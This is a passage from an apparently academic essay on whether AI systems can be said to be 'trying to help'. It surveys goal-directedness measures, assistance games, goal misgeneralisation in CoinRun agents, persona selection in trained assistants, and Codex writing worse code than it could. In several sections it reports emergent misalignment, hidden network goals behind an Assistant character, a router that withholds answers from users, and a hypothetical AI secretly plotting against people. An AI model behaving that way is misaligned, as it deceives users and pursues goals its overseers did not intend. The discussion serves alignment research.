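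In one test the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device to an observer who considered only agents with a fixed goal, but like an agent to one who allowed that goals could change. Similarly, if a language model's aims change during a conversation, an observer looking for one constant aim may wrongly conclude that it has none.

The result also depends on how likely the observer thought a goal was to begin with. In terms of odds:

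odds after = odds before × A / D

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner keeps turning away from a rug where a baby is asleep. It might have the goal of not waking the baby, or it might just turn whenever it meets a thick edge. Before watching it, you put the odds that it has the goal at 1 to 20. Its movements that evening are 8 times more likely if it has the goal, so the odds rise to 8 to 20, a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. The evidence favours the goal, but the robot still probably doesn't have it. If you had started with even odds, as Orseau and colleagues do, the probability would now be about 89%. Starting from 1 to 20, a second, independent evening of equally strong evidence would raise the odds from 0.4 to 3.2, a probability of about 76%.

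The 29% is how confident you should be that the robot has the goal, not how much it wants the baby to sleep. The formula doesn't supply the starting odds. Someone who finds Keshet convincing might start close to zero for any language model, and then even strong evidence would make little difference. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is subjective, since you can describe any physical system as either an agent or a device.

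### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how well a goal predicts behaviour compared with pure chance. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. To predict what it will do, they use the most random behaviour that would achieve a given level of success, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, this gives:

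q(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

Here q is the predicted probability that the mouse makes decision d in situation s, U is how good the expected result would be for the goal, and the sum covers every decision d′ it could make. If β is zero the mouse moves at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it goes for the cheese. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses whichever β predicts the mouse best:

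MEG = max over β of the average of [log q(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of options. If there are several decisions, their scores are added together.

Suppose that getting the cheese is worth +1, missing it is worth −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, which makes q equal to 0.8 for moving towards the cheese. The average of log q is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random would give log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one decision between two options.

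A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. Likewise, an assistant that always thwarted its user would score as high as one that always helped. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could fix this by making the score negative for anything that does worse than chance.

They also tried the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without going over a cliff. The agent's score fell as its moves became more random. The score also fell when they made the target area larger, even though the agent was still doing as well as possible. More ways of behaving would reach the larger target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

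A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one would get the highest possible MEG score for a choice between two options, if we measure it against the room's temperature. This result is much clearer than Dennett's borderline verdict, because MEG tests only whether the goal predicts behavior better than chance, not whether a simple rule would predict it just as well. A strong chess program could score much higher because it makes many decisions, each with many options.

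To measure how goal-directed a chat assistant is, we would need to look at some effect of its text, such as whether the user's program now works. Measuring its goal-directedness towards the text itself would be pointless, because we could credit any system that always responds in the same way with the goal of producing exactly those responses. MacDermott and colleagues add that if a system takes instructions, we must count the instruction as part of the goal.

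This is close to the difference between the *de re* and *de dicto* readings of Christiano's definition. A shopper who buys apples for one customer and oranges for another may seem to have no consistent goal if we look only at the fruit, but scores highly if we look at whether the fruit matches the order. A high score wouldn't show that the shopper cares what the customers want, since the shopper might only be matching fruit to words. A low score could reflect a lack of skill rather than motive.

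## Which abilities does trying to help someone require?

To be trying to help in Christiano's *de dicto* sense, a system needs a goal that is about a person and what they want, which a chess program that aims only to win doesn't have. This seems to require four abilities. The system must be able to tell that there is someone to help, treat what they want as something it could be wrong about, change course when it gets evidence about what they want, and choose what to do in light of those wants. Each requirement is easy to state so strongly that it excludes people who are obviously trying to help.

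### Telling that there is someone to help

A heating system heats a house whether or not anyone is home, which is a good reason to deny that it is trying to keep anyone warm.

A helper needn't know who it is helping. A man who salts an icy pavement before dawn is trying to help whoever walks there, even if he never meets them. He only needs to think that somebody will come. Recognising a specific person matters for Christiano's narrower question of whether an AI is aligned with that person.

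A helper that mixes people up has often just made a mistake. A waiter who swaps two tables' orders, for example, is still trying to serve both. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that works for several people who may want very different things. The people first demonstrate their preferences, though some may have an incentive to mislead the robot, and it then tries to maximize their total benefit. Such a robot needs to track who wants what to do its job well, but it could mix people up and still be trying to help them.

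### Treating a wish as something one can have wrong

A shopper who brings everyone oranges may be right about what H wants, but only by luck. "Buy oranges" differs from "buy what H wants, which is probably oranges" only if the shopper can consider that H might want something else.

What H wants can also differ from what H says. In the comments on his post, Christiano wrote that he could be mistaken if asked what he wanted his robot to do, because his preferences may depend on facts he doesn't know. For example, someone who asks for a taxi to the station may not know that the trains are on strike.

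This requirement may demand too much thought. The 18-month-olds who handed back a dropped object were surely trying to help, but they probably didn't consider whether they had misjudged what the adult wanted. They did respond to whether the adult wanted the object back, so perhaps it is enough to act differently when the person wants something different. This weaker requirement seems better because it includes the toddlers, but some very simple machines also meet it.

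Another objection is that people may not have the intentions an AI is supposed to be right or wrong about. In the discussion of *intent alignment seems incoherent*, one commenter agrees that aligning an AI with people's long-term intentions makes little sense, since people don't have many, but thinks that following instructions as the person meant them still does. Following instructions in this way is enough for most weak systems. For example, H may not know what she wants to be doing in thirty years but still want apples this afternoon.

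### Changing course on evidence

A neighbour who mows your lawn as a surprise is trying to help, even if you were growing a meadow. It is harder to believe he is trying to help if he mows it again after you have told him you want a meadow.

Trying to help can't require actually changing course, though, because someone who lunges to catch your falling cup has no time to revise anything. It depends on how the helper would respond if they noticed new evidence. The helper also doesn't have to accept all the evidence at face value. A grandmother who keeps refilling your plate may have heard you say you are full and decided you are being polite. She has responded to the evidence, although she has drawn the wrong conclusion.

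Some AI systems may be weak in this respect. Developers often train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) argues that language models trained in this and related ways tend to ignore a partner's interventions, even ones that may be well meant. A partner's suggestion about the task may be bad, and it differs from evidence about what the user wants, but an assistant that ignored its user's corrections in the same way would be like the neighbour with the mower.

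### Choosing means in light of the wish

A helper's estimate of what someone wants has to guide its actions towards satisfying that want. A con man can tell that there is someone there, studies what they want, knows that he may have misread them, and adjusts quickly when he has. But he isn't trying to help, because he uses what he learns to exploit them.

Someone can try to help while having an ulterior motive. A paid assistant who, like Ludwig's runner, cares only about the money can still be trying to get you your fruit. The helper also doesn't need many options, or good ones. A lookout who can only shout or keep quiet can still be trying to help. Ruben's point about hopeless procedures applies here too, since a friend who brings you a useless cold remedy is trying to make you better.

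### Is communication necessary?

Christiano's example is an assistant that "can't recognize or communicate with H". This most naturally means that it can do neither, so he isn't committed to saying that every helper must communicate. That would be a strange requirement, since a passer-by who gives first aid to an unconscious stranger is trying to help, and so is a parent caring for a newborn.

Machines can also get evidence about people's wishes by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers an objective from what a person does, instead of being given one by developers. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls an early robot that she controlled by moving in front of a Kinect, a motion-tracking camera. She says the robot was "trying" to figure out which object she wanted it to pick up. Moving an arm to steer a robot is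 evidence of what you want, though it isn't the same as telling the robot.

Behavior can be poor evidence of what someone wants. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, points out in Quanta Magazine that people often behave irrationally and in ways that contradict their values. A machine that watched someone trying to give up smoking might conclude that they wanted cigarettes, unless they could tell it that they wanted to stop. People can also describe wishes about situations that have never come up, such as what should happen to their house if they fall ill. Communication therefore lets a helper serve many wishes that it could not otherwise discover, but trying to help doesn't seem to require it.

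### Five examples

The table applies the list to some familiar cases, using the weaker version of the requirement about wishes.

| System | Can tell that there is someone to help | Responds to what they want as something that could be otherwise | Changes course on evidence about it | Acts in light of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Spam filter | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
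| Guide dog | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Code completer | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Chat assistant | Yes | Disputed | Mostly | Yes |

A thermostat responds to evidence about the temperature, but not to evidence about anyone's wishes. If a toddler turns the dial to 30°C, the heating comes on even if nobody wants the room that warm.

If you keep marking a shop's newsletter as spam, a filter that learns from your choices will start to hide it. Your colleague's filter may let the same newsletter through because she reads it. Still, neither filter seems to estimate what its owner wants to see. Nothing it does depends on there being an owner, since it only compares new messages with old ones and would sort them the same way if a random number generator had produced the same marks.

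A guide dog knows its handler, and trainers teach it to disobey an order to walk forward when a car is coming. The dog seems to distinguish what its handler wants from what the handler has said, but it may just have learned to stop for cars, as Povinelli and Vonk's doubts about chimpanzees would suggest. It doesn't know that its handler is going to the dentist, but it turns left when the handler wants to go left, and it keeps track of where the handler is. On the weaker requirement, it can be trying to help, even if it works for praise.

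A code completer suggests the rest of a line while a programmer types. Its suggestions depend on the code so far, which is good evidence of what the programmer wants. But the completer may only be predicting text. If the earlier lines are full of mistakes, an accurate prediction of the next line may include another mistake, which the programmer doesn't want. Whether the completer suggests the mistake or the correct line is therefore some evidence of whether it is only predicting text or responding to what the programmer wants.

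Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, test chat models for a similar difference. A model that understands what users want should respond in the same way to different wordings of the same request, and differently to different requests. To get new wordings, they translated requests through a series of languages and back into English. They then divided the variation in a model's answers into three shares:

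intent + wording + remainder = 1

The intent share is the portion of the variation in a model's answers that depends on what the user wants, and the wording share is the portion that depends on how the user phrases it. The remainder is the variation between answers to an identical prompt. If 70% of the variation in a model's suggested travel budgets depended on the trip and 10% on the phrasing, the remainder would be 20%.

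Researchers tested five models from the LLaMA and Gemma families on tasks such as travel and finance. Within each family, larger models usually had a higher intent share, but the gains were uneven and often modest. Larger models were also more sensitive to wording. The intent and wording shares can both rise if the remaining share falls.

Kunievsky and Evans deliberately measure consistency rather than correctness. A model that knows only the economy of 2020 may give the same outdated answer to every wording of a question about 2023, and they count that consistency as a sign of understanding. This fits Christiano's separation of motive from knowledge. But, as with MEG, an assistant that always thwarted its users could score highly, so the test doesn't show whether a model that registers what users want is trying to provide it.

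### A program that estimates wishes

It is possible to write a very small program that explicitly estimates what its user wants. The mathematics comes from *assistance games*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human H and a robot R act in the same world, and both receive the same reward:

reward = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human H and the robot R, and θ stands for what H wants. Only H observes θ. R starts with a probability for each possible value of θ, and can revise these probabilities as it watches H act. H also knows the starting probabilities. Because H and R share a reward, H has a reason to teach and R has a reason to learn, although neither has teaching or learning as a separate goal.

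Suppose that H wants either apples or oranges, and the program gives apples a probability of 0.6. The right fruit is worth 1 and the wrong fruit 0. Asking costs 0.1, because it interrupts H, and H always answers truthfully. The program compares:

buy apples: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

buy oranges: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

ask, then buy: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

So it should ask. If the probability of apples were 0.95, buying them would be worth 0.95 and asking would still be worth 0.9, so it should buy them without asking.

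The program also responds to the other considerations Christiano listed for deciding whether to ask. If H is in a meeting and interrupting subtracts 0.5 from the value of the outcome, the program should buy apples even at a probability of 0.6. If the fruit is for an important guest and the right kind is worth 10, the program should ask even at 0.95, since asking is worth 9.9 and buying apples only 9.5.

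It can also learn without asking. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.6 that H wants apples, then sees H throw away a bag of uneaten oranges. It judges that H is 16 times as likely to do this if H wants apples than if H doesn't. The odds that H wants apples rise from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1.5 × 16 = 24, a probability of 0.96. It should now buy apples without asking H.

### Does the program try to help, or only calculate?

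The program stores a number that represents what H wants, changes it in response to evidence, and acts on the result. If that is all that trying to help requires, then even a system with very low capability, such as a few lines of code, can try to help.

But suppose that a mining company uses the same code to choose between two ways of processing a rock, one for copper ore and one for iron ore. The right process scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and ordering a laboratory test subtracts 0.1. The program orders the test when the probability of copper is 0.6, but not when it is 0.95. It does exactly the same sums as before, but nobody would say that it is trying to help the rock. One program is about a person and the other is about a rock because of how people have connected each to the world.

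One reply is that the rock doesn't provide everything in the full assistance game, where H knows that the robot is watching and can act to inform it. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what the robot should conclude from an action depends on H's whole way of acting, and H's best action may depend on what the robot currently believes. If H peels an orange that she obviously isn't hungry for, a robot that expects people to eat what they peel will have trouble explaining this, but one that expects her to teach can take it as a hint.

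To handle such hints, a robot needs to represent someone who is taking account of what the robot knows, and this may count as recognising that there is someone to help. A sceptic could argue that the robot is still only testing rocks, with more calculation, because *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduces finding the best pair of strategies to a standard kind of problem, in which a single decision-maker can't observe everything that matters. But the reduction shows how to calculate the strategies, and H is still part of the problem.

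The fruit program has none of these abilities. It has no way to tell that H is there, and more skill at choosing fruit would not give it one. It is better to say that the program calculates and that its owner uses it to help. A robot that plays the full game is a disputed case, like the guide dog.

Mitchell might think that trying to help requires more than this. The Santa Fe Institute quotes her as saying that machines must grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach them ethical ones. She has in mind concepts such as kindness, which are harder to grasp than the concept of fruit. A program needs few concepts to tell whether someone wants apples or oranges, but many more to choose fruit that would cheer up a friend in hospital.

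Shah later described intent alignment as a kind of generalisation of assistance games. An AI that is trying to help should form beliefs about what the person cares about and gather evidence to improve those beliefs, because doing so is useful. He hoped that such an AI could do this without the formal game's assumptions, such as that the human has a fixed reward function and knows what it is.

### Wrong about the wish, or after something else?

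Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, raised a harder problem in the comments on Christiano's post. A program for inverse reinforcement learning that makes bad assumptions about how people behave may infer entirely the wrong wishes and act on them. Kosoy asked how to distinguish being wrong about what the user wants from pursuing something unrelated to it. She suspected that the answer depends partly on how we interpret the program.

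Suppose a bug makes the fruit program read all evidence backwards, so that when H throws away oranges, it becomes more confident that she wants them. Its purchases would be the same whether it is trying to get H what she wants and is badly wrong about people, or is trying to get her whatever she doesn't want and is very good at it.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussions, similarly told Christiano that some errors must be so severe that an AI making them no longer counts as trying to do what the user wants, but he didn't know which ones. Christiano replied that he didn't have a more formal definition and that there may be no sharp division between success and failure.

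He distinguished moral error from misalignment. An AI that does something terrible because it hasn't realised that people would object has made a moral error. If an AI secretly plots to kill everyone, though, it is misaligned. Its secrecy shows that it knows people don't want this, so ignorance can't explain the plot. This is a good test for an AI that can keep secrets, but it can't be applied to the fruit program, which is unable to keep them.

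Asking what would correct a mistake is a test that also works for simpler systems. Parents who push their daughter to play the piano may wrongly think that she loves it. If they let her stop when she tells them she doesn't, they were probably trying to make her happy. Likewise, if the fruit program misreads only H's actions, she can say that she wants apples and it will buy them. It then makes sense to say that it was wrong about her wishes. A robot may even notice by itself that something is wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* mentions robots that lose confidence in response to certain human actions and choose not to act. A robot pursuing some other goal would not have this reason to stop.

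If the program reads H's words backwards too, nothing she sincerely says will correct it. But she could learn to get apples by asking for oranges. The program would then serve her as well as an ordinary one does, even though its code hadn't changed. Kosoy seems right about this case, because the code alone doesn't determine whether the program is getting H what she wants or the opposite.

The distinction is still useful. The more ways H has to correct a system, the more reason there is to call its failures mistakes about what she wants. The distinction is hardest to apply to tiny programs, which respond to so little that almost any description of their aim fits. But Kosoy was worried about powerful systems, whose well-intentioned mistakes might be sophisticated plans that are catastrophic for the user.

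Someone studying the fruit program can at least ask its programmer, who meant one of its numbers to stand for what H wants. Evidence about a neural network has to come from its behaviour, its internal workings, or what its developers trained it to do.

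## Is a narrow system trying to do what it was trained to do?

Every trained system has a training objective, even if it performs badly. If that objective were also the system's motive, a program trained to win at chess would be trying to win, and a spam filter would be trying to sort email correctly.

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano gives human evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't aim at fitness. For example, a man can choose to spend his savings on a sailing boat instead of a fourth child without being mistaken about what he wants.

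*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) suggests why selection has this result. People care about things like food and love, which went along with having descendants in our ancestors' surroundings. These proxies for fitness are often simpler to pursue than fitness itself and bring rewards more often. An animal with little experience may even leave more descendants by pursuing proxies than by pursuing fitness directly.

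The analogy between evolution and training is loose, because evolution acts on genes and each brain then does its own learning, whereas training adjusts a network directly. The analogy shows that a motive can differ from the objective that produced it, but not how often this happens in machines.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues looked for such differences in reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that scores points. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles,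 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent's abilities carried over to the new levels, but it seemed to be pursuing something other than what had earned the reward. This is called goal misgeneralisation.

There is some evidence against the possibility that the agent wanted the coin and expected to find it at the end of the level. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. If the agent had wanted the coin, seeing one should have raised the estimate.

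The success rate alone could have misled an observer into thinking the agent was trying to get the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the difference. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down forever, ignoring a coin to its left.

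The agent might instead have been trying to move right or to reach the wall, and it is harder to say which. When Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding some unclear cases. This is a mistake only if the researchers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training gave it no way to tell which they wanted.

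### Why stumbling would show nothing

These conclusions depend on the agent's competence. If it had fallen into the first pit whenever the coin moved, nobody could have said it was trying to move right.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points, although it could observe its own rewards. In a separate test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. The agent failed at the task both times, but only the first failure suggests that it had an aim, which was to follow its partner.

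Shah and colleagues therefore diagnose goal misgeneralisation only if the system has the abilities the intended task requires. Roughly, this means that a little more training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour must also be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal. They don't require the system to represent a goal internally or to "desire" to pursue it.

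Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' agents-and-devices calculation to simulated systems on a small grid. One system kept going to where its goal used to be, and the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that it was an agent. Another got stuck when its starting point moved, and the probability was only about 0.07. That low figure doesn't show what the second system would have pursued if it had been more capable.

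This kind of evidence about motives requires some ability, but the ability can be very narrow. The CoinRun agent can only play CoinRun, and it still makes sense to ask whether it is after the coin. That doesn't mean it makes sense to ask whether it is trying to help. Its developers wanted it to get coins, and before they moved the coin, it looked as if it was trying to do what they wanted, at least on the *de re* reading. Moving the coin suggested it wasn't even doing that. The *de dicto* reading never applied, because nothing in the game represented the developers or their wishes.

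### What later work adds

Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent did much better if the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of its training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explores what to do when levels that would expose the wrong goal are rare. Standard training aims for a high average reward. If the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs right could get 99.9% of the best possible average, so training that only gets close to the best average may never correct it.

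The alternative is to minimise the worst expected regret, where

regret = best possible reward − reward obtained

An agent that misses the coin in the odd level has a regret equal to the coin's full value, so the level matters however rare it is. The paper proves that, in its formal setting, goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In experiments with computer-generated grids, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard training method, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. Even a perfect regret-based method could correct only for situations that the developers had allowed for.

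*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the split between goals and capabilities as a sensible way to describe behaviour, but doesn't build its agents around it. The agents generate their own targets, and another component can reject bad ones. That component judges a target partly by estimating whether the agent can reach it, so improving this judgement reduces failures of both goals and capabilities. The targets such an agent pursues therefore depend partly on its estimate of its own abilities.

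*Institutional AI* (2026) calls studies of goal misgeneralisation the most direct empirical evidence that goals emerge spontaneously, and cites the coin, maze and key-collecting experiments. These experiments are good evidence that an agent's behaviour can fit a goal nobody rewarded. Whether the agents have goals in any fuller sense is a separate question, which Shah and colleagues deliberately left out of their definition of goal misgeneralisation.

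### Writing the goal into the program

Perhaps developers could avoid all this by writing the goal into the program. Some alignment researchers apparently doubt that this would be enough. In one online exchange, a participant described a view he thought was common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of alignment. The view was that most of the difficulty lies in getting from a system that has X as its explicit goal to one that is actually trying to achieve X. Another participant thought this was the wrong way to put the institute's view. He said the institute wants to work out how to build systems that properly choose actions for their consequences, which it thinks researchers cannot yet do.

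A program can contain a goal and not try to achieve it. If a programmer adds a line to a thermostat's code that sets a variable called "goal" to "make the family happy", and no other line reads that variable, the thermostat will work exactly as before. *danger of suggestive terminology* quotes an old warning about giving parts of AI programs names like "goal" or "understand". Ordinary programmers find it useful to name things by their purposes, but in AI the name can make people think the program has achieved the purpose.

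The CoinRun agent is a less artificial example. Its critic calculates a number for how good each situation is, and this number helped to train the actor. But the trained actor walks past the situation with the highest number. Someone who found the critic inside the agent and assumed its number represented the agent's goal would predict the wrong behaviour.

Whether the gap is one of motive or capability seems to depend on how the stored goal is connected to the agent's actions. If a program searches for actions that serve its goal but searches badly, a better search would bring it closer to the goal, so it is natural to say that it is trying but lacks ability. If no part of the program uses the goal to choose actions, improving the rest of the program won't bring it closer to the goal. For example, a more skilful CoinRun actor would just get past the wall sooner.

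### The predictor and the character

With language models, it is also unclear whether the one trying would be the network or a character in the text it produces. The network was originally trained to predict text, so one might say it is only trying to continue the text, as people have said of the code-writing model Codex. But the text may be about an assistant who is trying to fix someone's boiler.

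Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the helpful assistant as a role that the model plays. A developer can put a description of the assistant and some sample dialogue before the conversation. The most likely continuation is then what such an assistant would say. They call the underlying system a simulator and hold that it has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, though the characters it produces can appear to have them.

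They also think the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, instead of settling on one in advance. They compare this to a game in which you ask the model to think of an object and try to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When you give up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If you regenerate that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it hadn't chosen one at the start.

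The account allows for honest mistakes. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues interpret the model as playing a character who wants to tell the truth but has outdated information. In Christiano's terms, this character could be aligned even though nothing behind the character has a motive.

They admit that the distinction starts to look "a little moot" once a model can send emails or move money, since a user whose money is stolen loses just as much if the model was only playing a thief. They were also writing about text predictors without further training, and weren't sure that the division between simulator and character would still hold after it.

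### How training selects a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistant, apply the idea to trained assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, a model first learns to simulate many characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. They treat each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like.

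This may explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, which researchers call emergent misalignment, and why this doesn't happen if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. A person who secretly adds security holes to other people's programs is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request may just be trying to help. The two sets of examples reward nearly the same code but suggest different motives. If this is right, it is a mistake to infer an assistant's motive from the outputs that training rewarded.

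Marks and colleagues also describe the model as "trying" to simulate the Assistant and sometimes failing. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered no, then said that the sum was correct and apologised. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor who has received contradictory directions. A novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C may make a fictional brilliant chemist say so. So an assistant's bad answer might come from a character who doesn't want to help, from a willing character who is mistaken, or from a model that can't portray the character properly.

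They are unsure whether the Assistant's motives account for everything the system does. What they call the operating system view holds that the network is like a neutral simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. The shoggoth view holds that the network has alien goals of its own, which the Assistant character hides. The router view lies in between and holds that training gives the network a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play.

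The example of a router, which selects the character a model plays, shows how a system could mislead a user without any character doing so. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would honestly say he doesn't know, and Alice would never be asked about them. Both might be doing their best for the user while the system as a whole withheld the answer.

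An experiment by Marks and colleagues is evidence that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the model would get a probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water supply. In one version, the model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it favoured the outcome the Assistant preferred, while the same model before post-training was typically close to even. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other text the network writes, though the network may instead have acquired preferences of its own.

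### Does the model only play the part?

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix to leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires. In a debate reported in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he objected to talk of role-play, writing that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Lindsey asked what the model is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. Saying that it realises Kennedy would be odd, but if it only plays Kennedy, we need a reason to think it doesn't only play the Assistant too.

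Training may have treated the Assistant and Kennedy differently. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models with post-training can recognise when they are generating the text themselves, but models without it can't. The paper interprets this as recognition of the Assistant in particular. On that reading, the Assistant has a special place in the network that Kennedy lacks, though an actor may also know one part far better than the others.

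*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that quasi-desires are too easy to have. Even ELIZA, the imitation psychotherapist, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. If quasi-desires were enough for trying, almost any chatbot, however simple, could be trying to help.

Another doubt is whether anything in a conversation lasts long enough to have an aim. A model does a separate round of calculation for each token. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that little connects these rounds except the transcript, so the persisting character is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that each round also draws on stored results from the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the 101st token has this many separate links to earlier positions:

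8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

Beckmann and Butlin think the best candidates for a mind are the model as it runs in one conversation, the character in that conversation, and the character across many conversations, but they don't choose between them. We can ask whether an assistant is trying to help people in general only if the mind is the character across many conversations.

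### Small and untuned models

A model without post-training has no default Assistant character. It can produce a helpful assistant if the prompt calls for one, but a different prompt will produce a swindler just as readily. On the role-play account, there is no general answer to whether such a model is trying to help, because the question applies only to the character that a particular prompt produces.

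An example from Shah and colleagues shows that the same behaviour can fit different descriptions. They gave Gopher, a large text predictor, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" They describe Gopher as having the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering. On the role-play account, it may have been continuing the part of a computer that always asks first. Both descriptions predict the needless question without implying that Gopher was trying to spare the user trouble.

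Small models with post-training are harder to judge. They have the same kind of links between tokens as large ones, only fewer. A model with four heads in each of four layers would still have 1,600 links at the 101st token, so a lack of continuity is a poor reason to deny that small models have aims. A better reason is that they may not represent any character in enough detail. We can say that a novelist has portrayed a kind doctor badly if we have reason to think she meant to portray one. If a tiny model writes "Happy to help!" and then wanders off the subject, it may have failed to portray a helpful assistant, or it may have learned only that such phrases often begin replies. The evidence for an Assistant inside the network comes mostly from much larger models, and Marks and colleagues list the effect of scale among the questions they want studied.

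## How can a failure to try be told from an inability?

A language model that gives a bad answer may have been unable to give a better one, or it may not have been trying to. In the experiments with infants and chimpanzees, the researchers knew which adults were pretending to be unwilling and which were pretending to be unable, because they had told them how to act. Researchers don't have this knowledge about a language model, so they have to find out separately what it can do.

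OpenAI researchers made an early attempt to tell a failure to try from an inability in Codex, a language model they had further trained on code from GitHub. In an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) consider whether Codex was aligned. They were looking for problems that would persist as models improved, and might even get worse. They found Christiano's definition ambiguous here, because it is unclear how far a model like Codex has intentions. But given its training objective, they thought Codex was better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to be helpful.

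As with the code completer, these descriptions lead to different predictions about what will follow bad code. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to continue confused or insecure code with more of the same, even if it could do better. They also expected it to occasionally add a flaw to a fairly good file, presumably because human programmers do.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" proposes sufficient conditions for misalignment that can be tested without first settling what Codex intended. Under these conditions, a model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

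"Capable" covers abilities that the model doesn't normally show. Researchers might bring these out by rewording the prompt, training the model a little more, or altering the network. The extra training must use much less data than the original training, so that it reveals an ability instead of teaching one. Success at another task that requires the ability is also evidence of it. For example, a model that adds three-digit numbers correctly can presumably add 4 and 3, even if it gets that sum wrong when asked. This isn't certain, because the model may add long numbers by a method that never involves adding single digits.

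### Three buggy examples

Chen and colleagues gave Codex 158 short programming problems and ran tests to check whether each program worked. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that stops one too early. Before each new problem, they showed Codex three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

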